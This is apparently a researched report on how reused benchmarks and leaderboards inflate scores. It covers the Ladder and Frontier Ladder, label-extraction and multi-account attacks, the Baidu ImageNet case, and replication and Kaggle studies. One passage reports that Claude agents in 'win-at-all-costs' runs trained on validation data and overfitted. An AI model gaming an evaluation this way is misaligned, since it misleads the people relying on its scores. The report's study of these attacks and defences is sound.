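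The Shaky Ladder's error bound shrinks faster with sample size than the plain Ladder's, but its logarithmic factors are larger, so it is lower only on large samples. With constants dropped and 100 submissions, the Shaky Ladder's error scale is 19 percentage points on 1,000 labels, compared with 17 for the plain Ladder. On a million labels, it is 1.3 points, compared with 1.7.

Hardt found an attack under which the two methods perform differently. Against the plain Ladder, someone who submits randomly guessed answer sheets soon stops getting feedback, because random sheets rarely beat the best one so far. But an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can get them wrong on purpose at first and then correct a few at a time. The total then keeps rising, so the displayed score keeps revealing how well the guesses on the hard questions did. Hardt proved that no method whose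 displayed scores stay close to the actual sample scores can get its error below about n^(−1/3). The result applies to both of Blum and Hardt's versions.

In simulations of the majority-vote attack, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the damage. This is less noise than the theorem requires, but with 1,000 labels the standard deviation is still 9.5 percentage points.

Reducing the leaderboard's error below n^(−0.4) is likely to be difficult. Hardt shows how to turn any leaderboard method into a method for answering general queries. The query is hidden in a series of artificial submissions, each better than the last by a known amount, and the answer comes from seeing which submission changes the displayed score. A more accurate leaderboard would therefore also improve on the best known method for answering a small number of general queries, a problem theorists have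 been stuck on for years.

### Overfitting on small samples

The Ladder can fail badly when a contest has only a few hundred patients, as medical contests often do. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) tested the version that sets its margin with a significance test. They used shuffled data, in which no attribute could really predict the outcome. One dataset was a simulation with 120 cases and 1,000 attributes. Another came from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, with 300 measurements from brain scans. They split each dataset about equally into training, public and final parts, so the simulation had only about 40 public cases.

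A simpler attack submits one model per attribute and combines the attributes with the best displayed scores. The Ladder withstood this attack because most submissions do not change the displayed score, so the attacker cannot rank them.

The step-forward attack does much better by going in rounds:

1. The attacker submits one model per attribute and notes which submission moved the display last. Its attribute fits the public cases well, if only by luck.
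2. The attacker keeps that attribute, adds each of the others to it in turn, and again notes the last submission to move the display.
3. The attacker repeats this, adding one attribute per round.

After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions on the simulated data, the displayed error had fallen to about 0.4. The expected error on the final part was still close to 1, which is about the error from guessing the average for everyone. The attack also overfitted the Alzheimer's data, though less so when the organizer demanded a stricter margin.

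None of this contradicts Blum and Hardt's theorem, which covers the fixed-step version with bounded scores. The theorem wouldn't help much at this size anyway, because its error scale is about 61 points on a yes/no test with 40 labels and 10,000 submissions.

As a remedy, Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose that the organizer draw random resamples of the public cases and display the average score over them. With ten resamples, the displayed score fluctuates enough to hide which submission produced the last real rise, but with 100 or 1,000 it is too steady to hide this. An attacker can still cancel the fluctuation by submitting the same model many times and averaging the results, so the organizer has to cap submissions or reject duplicates. The team suggests that with these methods, a contest now limited to three submissions might safely allow 30 or 300, but they have no theorem for the right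 number. Their attacks are also far more aggressive than the behavior they expect from most participants.

### Participants with several accounts

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. Zheng extended the theorem to a participant with M accounts, and the error then grows like

(M log k / n)^(1/3).

Under the Ladder, extra submissions from one account barely increase the error scale, but using eight accounts doubles it. A participant who opens a new account for every submission gets a score each time, and the Ladder then protects against overfitting no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

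Exact ranks can also reveal the labels, even if the organizer hides all scores. In Zheng's example, a participant submits a random answer sheet from account A, changes one answer, and submits the new sheet from account B. The two ranks show which sheet is better, and therefore which answer is right. The participant then continues from the better sheet, alternating accounts, and can recover 1,000 labels in about 1,000 submissions. Organizers can prevent this by giving participants with similar scores the same rank.

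The best-known case of multiple accounts involved the Chinese technology company Baidu and the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an image-recognition contest whose test server allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of them in five days in March. The organizers said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team not to submit anything for 12 months. The team apologized for what it called a mistake. Baidu later fired the scientist responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

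The margins were small. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu claimed an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. On a test of 100,000 images, the standard error at these rates is about 0.07 points. Picking the best of 200 equally good entries would lower the measured error by about 0.18 points if their errors were independent, and by much less if the entries were slight variations on one system. So lucky selection alone probably doesn't explain the whole lead over Google. But the organizers also objected that the extra scores let the team use the test data to choose its research directions, and nobody can calculate how much that helped.

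Extra accounts are still a problem. In *How to catch a cheater?* (2026), a forum thread on the competition platform Zindi, a participant listed eight accounts that had apparently all appeared on the same day and used their full ten submissions. Zindi removed the listed users and several others from the leaderboard. A participant replied that these were only the secondary accounts and that whoever ran them was still competing. Another, whose account was on the list, pointed out that it was older than the rest.

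### A cap on each participant and a cap on the total

Even if everyone obeys the rules, a cap on entries per participant doesn't limit the total, which also depends on how many people join. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in one contest, or only about ten per team. In the photo contest, the average was about nine.

As with the 20 developers sharing one test, the harm from a large total depends on how much the teams learn from one another. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* forbid private code sharing between teams but allow participants to share code with everyone through the platform. This policy is fair to participants, but it makes the contest more like one in which teams pool their feedback.

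Identity checks would make it harder for one person to get around a per-participant cap by opening several accounts. Participants in the Zindi thread discussed requiring identity documents, as they said Kaggle does through an outside company. They also discussed the drawbacks, including the cost of reviewing documents, legal duties to protect the data, and people deciding not to join. One suggested closing registration a week or two before the deadline, which would prevent last-minute accounts without requiring documents. But identity checks do not limit the number of honest participants, so a large company could still enter 30 real employees under their own names. To prevent that, the organizer would have to count submissions by organization.

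A shared budget would directly limit the total number of submissions. Zindi already applies one to merged teams by deducting the members' earlier submissions from the team's allowance. For a whole contest, the organizer could allow 100 submissions and divide them among verified participants. On 1,000 labels, the coin-toss attack could then score at most about 60%, however many developers joined and even if they pooled all their feedback. With 20 developers, though, each would get only five submissions, and every newcomer would reduce the others' share.

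The organizer could also run a single Ladder for the whole field and display a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best score so far. Extra accounts would bring no extra feedback, and the total number of submissions would affect the error only through its logarithm. But teams behind the leader would learn almost nothing. Blum and Hardt suggest a compromise with one Ladder for each rank, so that feedback depends on an entry's rank rather than the account it came from. By Zheng's way of counting, the number of ranks then replaces M, so a table of ten ranks would have about twice the error scale of a single Ladder.

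## Reused benchmarks checked against fresh data

An attacker can quickly make a test's scores unreliable, but most developers are only trying to build better systems. To measure how much ordinary reuse inflates scores, researchers have retested the same systems on data that nobody had tuned against. The two best-known studies, one on image recognition and one on Kaggle contests, found far less overfitting than is possible in the worst case.

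### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a test of tiny photographs in ten categories. Researchers had tuned classifiers against it for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on the new set for a broad range of models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) added ImageNet and more models. For each test, the team collected new images from the original source and followed the original labeling instructions. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

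Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, as a few of them show:

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old and new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27, 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
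| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |

A drop like this can come from bad luck in the new sample, overfitting to the old one, or harder new images. Bad luck accounts for about one point at these sample sizes. The later models lost the least, and each point of improvement on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting explained the rest of the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images.

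Those slopes look better than they are, since a classifier with 98% accuracy has little room to fall. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that allows for this. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and accuracy is Φ of skill minus difficulty, where Φ is the normal distribution function from the attack formula. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every classifier, then Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) should be the same for all of them. For the three CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table it is 0.45, 0.44 and 0.45, a very good fit for methods spanning a decade. On ImageNet it rises from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best classifier, whose new accuracy is therefore about 1.5 points lower than AlexNet's figure would predict. Sampling error, a wider spread of difficulty or a little overfitting could explain that.

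The team points out that the comparison also cannot show whether reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would not change the order or the slope.

### Human labels made the new images harder

The extra difficulty came from the human judgments. To build ImageNet, its makers had shown candidate photographs to paid workers and kept those that most workers agreed on. Recht and colleagues did the same, and recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it matched its label. They then made three versions of the new test from one pool of photographs. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they matched the selection frequencies of the old test, and by 3.2 points when they required a frequency of at least 0.7. It rose by 2.1 points when they used the images that workers had picked most often. All three sets had correct labels, yet accuracy varied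 as much between them as it did among nearly all the neural networks tested.

Matching new photographs to old ones by the share of workers who accepted them made the new test harder, even though the averages looked equal. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that these shares were noisy estimates because only about ten workers had judged each image. The new photographs, from Flickr, included many doubtful ones, so one that eight of ten workers accepted probably had a lower true acceptance rate. An ImageNet photograph with the same eight votes probably had a higher true rate, because it came from a batch that had already passed a strict selection.

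Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the supposedly matched new ones 80.7% of the time. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5. Any uniform inflation from years of reuse would be part of that remainder, along with the effects of every other difference between the two sets.

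So the old ImageNet scores were probably too high by a few points at most, and the ranking of models was sound. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude, from a wider set of studies, that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how accurate any model is.

### 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because a random split makes the public and final parts of a test equally hard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared every submission's public score with its final score in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

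In 34 of the contests, the score was plain accuracy. For most of these, the average gap between public and final accuracy was within two points and was negative about as often as positive, as chance alone would produce. The best entries had the most opportunity to overfit, so the researchers looked at the top 10% separately. That group's public scores were about one point too high in an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions and slightly too low in a speech-recognition contest with nearly as many.

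Five of the 34 contests had much larger gaps. In one, participants identified floor surfaces from a robot's movements. The organizers had cut continuous recordings into pieces and assigned them to the two parts, so the split wasn't random. Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had 300, 418 and 500 test items in total.

The data don't settle whether small tests led to overfitting in these last three cases. With 90 public items, the standard error of a score can reach five points, and because all participants face the same items, an easy set raises everyone's score together. The gaps in the five contests also shrank among the best submissions, where overfitting should have widened them. A telecoms contest with just 180 public items and 1,259 submissions did not stand out. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect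 against overfitting, but note that a reliable rule would need a broader investigation.

A more sensitive analysis found traces of overfitting. The researchers calculated how likely each submission's gap would be under a random split of the test. Improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common in the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. The effect was small in absolute terms. On a test of 200,000 items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, and clusters of similar models can distort the calculation.

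The 86 contests with other scoring rules looked much the same. The exceptions included several contests where participants knew which items were in the public part or where the organizers released the test in stages.

Averages over thousands of submissions can hide a single team that overfits badly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* describes such a case in a contest with close to 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson. One team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. Its public results had a sharp peak that did not appear in the final data.

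Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether limiting test reuse makes results more reliable. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because Kaggle restricted how often teams could submit. The study shows that scores remained reliable under those limits, but it has no comparison group without them.

### Why the worst case did not occur

Theorists have proposed several explanations for these results, and more than one may be right.

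One explanation is that developers borrow from the same published methods, so their systems fail on many of the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have matched on 62%. When errors overlap this much, a test sample that happens to raise one model's score raises its rivals' scores by nearly as much, so picking the top scorer inflates the result only slightly. On a 1,000-item test, the scores of two equally good models typically differ by 1.9 points through chance if the models match on 62% of items, and by 1.2 points if they match on 85%.

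Mania and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. By the standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to measure 257,397 models, chosen in advance, to within one percentage point. Allowing for similarity raises the number of models about fourfold. Because the margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, it shrinks by only about 4% for any given number. A further theorem covers developers who react to scores, and there the gain can be as large as that from adding noise. The theorem requires that all the models a developer might have submitted, under any sequence of scores, resemble a small set of representatives. The ImageNet measurements don't test that condition.

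Another explanation is the number of possible answers. In the coin-toss attack, a wrong guess on a yes/no question reveals the right answer, while a wrong guess on a question with ten possible answers still leaves nine. Random answer sheets also score closer together when each question has more possible answers, so each score carries less information. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of queries an attacker needs for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers, as long as the number of queries is not too large. For the practical attack they designed, it grows with the square of the number of possible answers, so going from two to ten would multiply the queries needed by about 25.

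Prior knowledge weakens this protection. An attacker who already has a good ImageNet model can look at its two most likely labels for each image and ignore the other 998, which turns the problem back into a yes/no test. The team's most effective attacks used this trick. The protection therefore depends on how many answers are still plausible for the items that are still hard.

A third line of work concerns the analysts rather than the test. The majority-vote attack requires perfect memory, because the first answer sheet has to count as much as the last. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies analysts without such even recall. Some have a recency bias, so old results influence them less over time. Others have an anchoring bias and give the most weight to what they learned first. The stronger the bias, the closer the error comes to √(log k / n), the lower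 error of queries fixed in advance. If the majority-vote attacker submits 400 sheets on 1,000 labels but can use only the latest 20, for instance, forgetting lowers the reported accuracy from 69% to about 54.5%.

The theory describes a lone researcher better than a field, because papers and shared code preserve old results, and a community can combine them long after any one person has forgotten them. It also shows only what would follow if analysts forgot or anchored, without measuring how strongly real analysts do either.

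The remaining explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine explaining a model to a referee who knows the field well but has learned nothing since the test came out. If the explanation takes only a few hundred bits, the model is one of a limited number that could be described so briefly, and the counting argument for feedback transcripts applies to them. A developer may have looked at thousands of scores, but only the final recipe can carry information about the test. A recipe that specifies an architecture, a learning rate and a number of training steps is too short to hold much detail about 50,000 particular images.

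This idea is hard to test on human researchers because they can't choose to forget what they have seen, but AI research agents can start again without that memory.

### Testing the short-recipe explanation with AI agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu ran that test in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They used Claude agents on eight datasets, including image classification, census data, language modeling and human preferences between chatbot replies. Each run had these steps:

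1. An explorer agent trained models, submitted them, and saw only their scores on a hidden validation set. It went on for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Each time the explorer set a new record, a second agent read its notes and compressed the winning method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh agent received that prompt and the training data, and nothing else. It built a model from them.
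4. The researchers compared the fresh agent's model with the explorer's on the validation set.

With 32-token prompts, the fresh agents matched 38 of the explorer's 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short prompt left out important details. With an empty prompt, the fresh agents only roughly matched the explorer's first record, so the prompts were conveying real discoveries. One language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight.

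The explorers' scores on a holdout they never saw stayed close to their validation scores throughout. Sample size alone doesn't explain this, because an attacker submitting coin-toss guesses could gain nearly eight points in 300 queries on 5,000 yes/no labels, the size of the smaller validation sets. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because the agents had instructions to log every result in a table and write notes on each attempt.

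However, the standard for a match was rather loose. A fresh agent passed if it came within 5% of the explorer's result, so a score of 85.5% would count as reproducing 90%. Overfitting of about one point, the size seen in Kaggle contests, could easily go undetected. The formal guarantee is also loose, allowing an error of about 20 points on 5,000 labels for 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The experiment is better evidence that good recipes are short than that they contain no overfitting.

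The researchers also replaced the score that explorers saw after each submission with one bit, which told the agent whether it had beaten its previous best. (Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows a rounded score in addition to this bit.) On all eight datasets, the agents did as well on the holdout as they had with exact scores, or slightly better. At least for these agents, a score was useful mostly for showing whether a change had helped.

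One-bit feedback makes a proper confidence interval possible because the possible sequences of replies can be counted. The researchers fixed a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements before each run. Only one sequence can lead to the first improvement, since the first submission always counts as one, but about 14 million can lead to the seventh. With 5,000 labels, these counts give a 95% margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper calculation, which uses the fact that scores near 100% vary less, reduced the margins on the five classification tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points and always fell within the margins.

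To check that the prompt test could fail, the team tried to cause overfitting in the win-at-all-costs runs with open validation data. On some tasks they also cut that data to a few hundred items or added wrong labels. In every case the agents ended up training on the validation data, and they overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to match the inflated results at all 38 of these checkpoints. They also failed to match the results at 6 of the other 64.

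Catching all 38 is less impressive than it sounds, because the fresh agents had no validation data and could not have copied the trick even with a perfect description of it. The test works well against memorization, but nobody has yet shown that it would catch a slow drift caused by scores alone, because the ordinary runs produced no such drift.

### From image labels to human votes

Most of the evidence so far comes from large tests with fairly objective labels, but human checks are usually smaller and more subjective. GDPval's 220 open tasks are about a fiftieth of the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. If an organizer gave one-bit feedback on 300 human judgments, with the same limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the basic margin would be about 10 points at the first record and 19 at the seventh. Agents might still avoid overfitting to such a sample, but the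 guarantee would be too loose to confirm it.

Some of the explanations apply to human preference tests better than others. A vote between two replies has only two outcomes, so these tests lack the protection of many answer categories. Similarity between models may well still help, since many developers build chatbots by similar methods, though the 85% figure comes from image classifiers.

It is harder to tell whether the recipe for tuning a chatbot is short. The agents in the experiment all worked from fixed training data, but a company tuning a chatbot can also choose new training examples by their effect on human ratings. The recipe is still short if a simple rule picks the examples. But if staff pick 50,000 of them by hand over many rounds of feedback, no 32-token prompt will reproduce the result, and their choices can carry a lot of information about the test.

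An image classifier can't change what a photograph shows, but a chatbot writes the reply that people judge, and a more persuasive reply can change their verdict. The preference data in the agent experiment could not capture this effect, because people had voted on the replies beforehand and the models only had to predict the votes. On that task the fresh agents matched the explorer at all four records. This is encouraging for anyone who trains a predictor of human preferences on a stored set of votes, but it has little bearing on whether a system can mislead a live judge.

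Motives also differ. Most people behind the ImageNet models and Kaggle entries wanted a good score, but few tried to extract the hidden labels. The Higgs team and Baidu's extra ImageNet accounts show what can happen when someone tries harder to raise a score. A commercial developer whose sales depend on a ranking has a stronger reason to do this than a typical contestant.

An organizer can test whether developers have overfit to a human check by collecting fresh judgments, as the replication studies did. The ImageNet case suggests caution, because a new panel or a slightly different way of choosing tasks can move every score by several points without any overfitting. The organizer should therefore run both old and new systems on the fresh sample and see whether the newer ones' scores drop more. The sample also has to be large enough to show a difference. *MS MARCO* (2021), which covers a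 test of search engines with human relevance labels, compared a public leaderboard of 5,793 queries with 45 private ones. On the private queries, the top public entry ranked fourth on average by one measure and third by another. With only 45 queries, that could be mild overfitting or chance.

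## Leaderboards that report several scores at once

The fresh-data studies of ImageNet and Kaggle compared systems on one main score per test. Human evaluations of AI usually report several scores, because people want a chatbot to be helpful, accurate, safe and easy to talk to, and a model can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Combining the scores into a single ranking requires deciding how much each criterion counts. Each set of weights produces a separate ranking with a top score for developers to beat.

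For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots. Each participant talked with two anonymous models at once, then picked a winner overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety. A model from Mistral came second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust and safety. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on style and fluidity. Rankings also varied with voters' age, and the same Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55.

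Rankings also change with the type of task. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135,634 votes from the website LMArena into 53 topics. Visitors to the site vote by choosing between replies from two anonymous models. For some topics the ranking nearly matched the overall one (a correlation above 0.93), but for data processing the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The overall ranking weights topics by how often visitors ask about them, so programming counts for about 30%. The team built a prototype that lets users set their own weights.

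In July 2026 the website, now named Arena, added a ranking that combines human votes with factual accuracy, which AI search agents check claim by claim. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score by default. As that weight rises, most of the models that voters like best lose points, while OpenAI's models and the Grok models gain or hold steady. For AI agents, Arena publishes an overall index, six narrower ones and a separate Alignment Index, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

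Criteria with different names can produce similar rankings. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, tripling the weight of any one category of criteria moved no model by more than one place. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that a single common factor explained 67.1% of the variation in AI agents' scores across whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Some of that difference is probably noise, since one task measures a system less reliably than a whole benchmark does. A leaderboard that splits its results more finely therefore gives developers more chance differences to overfit to.

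### How many records a leaderboard allows

Publishing extra scores does little harm if nobody reacts to them. For 400 systems chosen in advance and 1,000 judgments, the 95% margin is 7.0 points with one score per system. If graders rate every answer on ten criteria, the same formula has to cover 4,000 scores, and the margin rises only to 7.7 points. This margin also covers every weighted average of a system's ten scores, because the average's error cannot exceed the largest error among them.

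Once developers react to the scores, a single-score leaderboard can limit what they learn by using Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. Few entries do. With several criteria, an entry that is mediocre overall may still set a record under some other weighting of the criteria, so the same rule may reveal more to developers.

Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three models and two criteria. The table uses helpfulness and safety as the criteria and lists the models' failure rates in order of submission.

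| Model | Helpfulness failures | Safety failures | Equal weights | Safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 10 points and the third sets no record, so a leaderboard that used only those weights would report nothing about the third model. But for a user who cares only about safety, the third model beats both of the others by at least 30 points. If users may choose their weights, each of the three models sets a record by at least 10 points under some choice of weights.

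*Frontier capacity* is the largest number of models that could arrive one after another with each new one beating all its predecessors by at least a fixed margin under some permitted weighting. With a single score and a margin of 10 points, it is 11, counting the first entry and ten improvements. If users may look at five criteria only one at a time, it is at most 51.

Mixing makes the number far larger. For five criteria and a 10-point margin, the simplest upper limit Allouah and Duchi prove is 11⁵, or about 161,000. The true figure could be much lower, but they also prove that capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria when the margin is small enough. For one simulation, they constructed a sequence of 4,096 record-setters on 36 criteria, with a margin of about two points.

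### From log k to √k

In the formal version, a developer submits a model in each round and a user requests a weighting. The organizer has to report the best true score so far under that weighting, to within a small fixed error. Both choices may depend on everything the organizer has reported before. Allouah and Duchi ask how many test items, n, the organizer needs for k submissions and d criteria:

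- If d stays fixed, n grows like log k, as it does with a single score.
- Once d reaches some constant multiple of log k, n grows like √k, the same rate as for unrestricted adaptive queries.
- In between, the cost of adaptivity grows exponentially with d.

Going from 10,000 submissions to a million would increase the required sample by 50% at the first rate and multiply it by 10 at the second. The switch comes early because each extra criterion multiplies the number of possible records. After roughly log k criteria, all k submissions can set a record. The theorem does not give a practical value for the constant, so an organizer can't use it to determine whether 10 criteria are too many.

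The proof shows how a record leaks information. The attacker prepares a sequence of entries in advance, each designed to set a record, and attaches one query to each, so that the query's average slightly shifts the entry's scores. The shift is too small to stop the entry from winning under its chosen weighting, so the organizer has to report a score that includes it. By subtracting the score prepared in advance, the attacker learns the answer to one query about the hidden sample in every round, even though the leaderboard was only supposed to track the best models.

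Publishing only the winner's name does not avoid the √k rate. The attacker can submit two entries with the same prepared scores, except that one entry includes the unknown query and the other includes a known value in its place. The winner's name shows which is larger, and repeated comparisons narrow down the unknown answer. Fixing the weightings in advance doesn't help either, because the attack can use a fixed list of weightings.

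In the simulation with 36 criteria, 2,000 test items and up to 4,096 submissions, the attacker submitted random predictors and combined those that had done well by luck. At the largest number of submissions, the error was more than four times as large with changing weightings as with one fixed score. (Both figures are 90th percentiles over 1,000 runs.)

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi's proposed protection, the Frontier Ladder, extends the Ladder to several criteria. The organizer keeps a list of score profiles, each with one failure rate per criterion, and starts with an imaginary model that fails at everything. Each submission then goes through these steps:

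1. The organizer measures the new model's failure rate on every criterion.
2. Among all permitted weightings, the organizer finds the one under which the model improves most on the best profile in the list.
3. The organizer compares that improvement with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.
4. If the improvement falls short, the list stays as it is.
5. If it passes, the organizer adds noise to each of the model's failure rates and puts the noisy profile on the list.
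6. The organizer answers the user's request with the best score in the list under the weighting the user asked for.

Step 2 has to cover every weighting, not only the one the current user requested. Suppose the list holds a model that never fails on helpfulness and always fails on safety, and the next model does the opposite. The new model looks useless if the current user cares only about helpfulness, but discarding it would give the wrong answer to a later user who asks about safety.

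Frontier capacity limits how often a model can pass step 3, and each pass uses up some of the sample's protection. The number of test items needed therefore grows roughly like the square root of the capacity. With one criterion, the method has about the same accuracy as Hardt's Shaky Ladder. For d criteria and an allowed error of ε, the proven requirement grows like

(1/ε)^(d/2 + 2)

with constants and logarithms dropped. At an error of 10 points, that is about 300 items for one criterion and 32,000 for five. An organizer can also ignore the structure of the criteria and simply add noise to each best score, which on the same rough scale takes √k/ε² items, or 10,000 for 10,000 submissions. By these figures, with five criteria the Frontier Ladder would save data only beyond about 100,000 submissions. Allouah and Duchi themselves leave open whether a simpler method could work with realistic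 sample sizes.

### An attack on four benchmarks

To see whether the problem could arise on real data, they attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria each. For every benchmark they had an archive of how each model scored on each question, and they used it like this:

1. They set aside some questions to choose two models that tend to fail on different items. They split the remaining questions at random into a reused part, which acts as the leaderboard, and a larger untouched part.
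2. The attacker submitted thousands of random routers. A router is a rule that sends each prompt to one of the two models, here by the equivalent of a coin toss.
3. The attacker kept the routers that the leaderboard's feedback showed to be doing well. For each prompt, a final router then followed the majority of those it had kept.

Only the final router used feedback. The attack was repeated in 250 trials per benchmark, with a new random split each time, and the attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With *per-task feedback*, the leaderboard showed a router's score on every task unless some earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. With *single-score feedback*, it showed only the overall score, and only when that score was a new record.

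| Benchmark | Criteria | Submissions | Score gap, per-task / single | False winners, per-task / single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 32,768 | 6.36 / 3.86 points | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 2,048 | 10.54 / 7.22 points | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 32,768 | 4.62 / 2.00 points | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 32,768 | 11.93 / 3.48 points | 100% / 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.36 / 4.14 points | 95.2% / 48.5% |

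The score gap is the largest difference, at any time in a trial, between the best published overall score and the best overall score on the untouched questions. The table gives the gap's 90th percentile, so nine trials in ten had a gap no larger than the value shown. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the untouched ones.

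No final router ranked first on the untouched questions. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker mixed the models ranked third and seventh in the full benchmark. The resulting router had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the untouched ones. The rank of 5.7 is about what one would expect from choosing between the two models by coin toss.

The amount of feedback explains much of the contrast. On HELM Lite, per-task feedback gave the attacker the task scores of nearly 13,000 random routers per trial. Under single-score feedback, only two routers set a record across all 250 trials, so the two-point gap in that column must come mostly from ordinary differences between the two sets of questions. On the other benchmarks, the single-score attacker saw about two records per trial, so most of its false winners probably came from picking the luckiest of thousands of routers, with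 little contribution from combining them.

Per-task feedback was still fairly restricted in this experiment, because the leaderboard hid every router that an earlier entry beat on every task. Public leaderboards often show all results. Arena, for example, has released the full history of its rankings, which covers dozens of categories and hundreds of models.

### Demanding a minimum improvement

Allouah and Duchi also tested a stricter rule, under which the leaderboard released scores only for entries that beat all earlier ones by a minimum amount. With per-task feedback, an entry qualified if it did so under at least one weighting of the tasks. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum of half a point cut the false-winner rate from 93.2% to 66.8% with per-task feedback, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score.

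Higher minimums reduced the rate further but also kept some real improvements off the leaderboard. If the rule requires a five-point improvement, a model that is truly four points safer than its rivals may never appear, and the best published score then falls behind the true best. When the team raised the minimum toward 20 points, the error in the published scores under per-task feedback began to rise again on three of the four benchmarks.

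### How far the attack applies to ordinary development

Allouah and Duchi say that their attacks show only that a vulnerability exists. Few developers submit 32,768 variants or choose them at random. To find out whether ordinary development causes overfitting, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh samples.

The result weakens one explanation for why ImageNet and Kaggle scores held up, which is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the current best and so behave as if they were using a Ladder. That habit protects much less against overfitting when "best" can be defined in many ways. Other explanations, such as the similarity between models, may still apply, but nobody has measured them across many weightings.

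The benchmarks in the attack used archived item scores, so no people rated anything during it. Calculating a router's score from the stored scores of its two models took very little effort. If human graders had to judge every answer afresh, 32,768 submissions on the 1,064 reused questions of HELM Capabilities would take about 35 million judgments.

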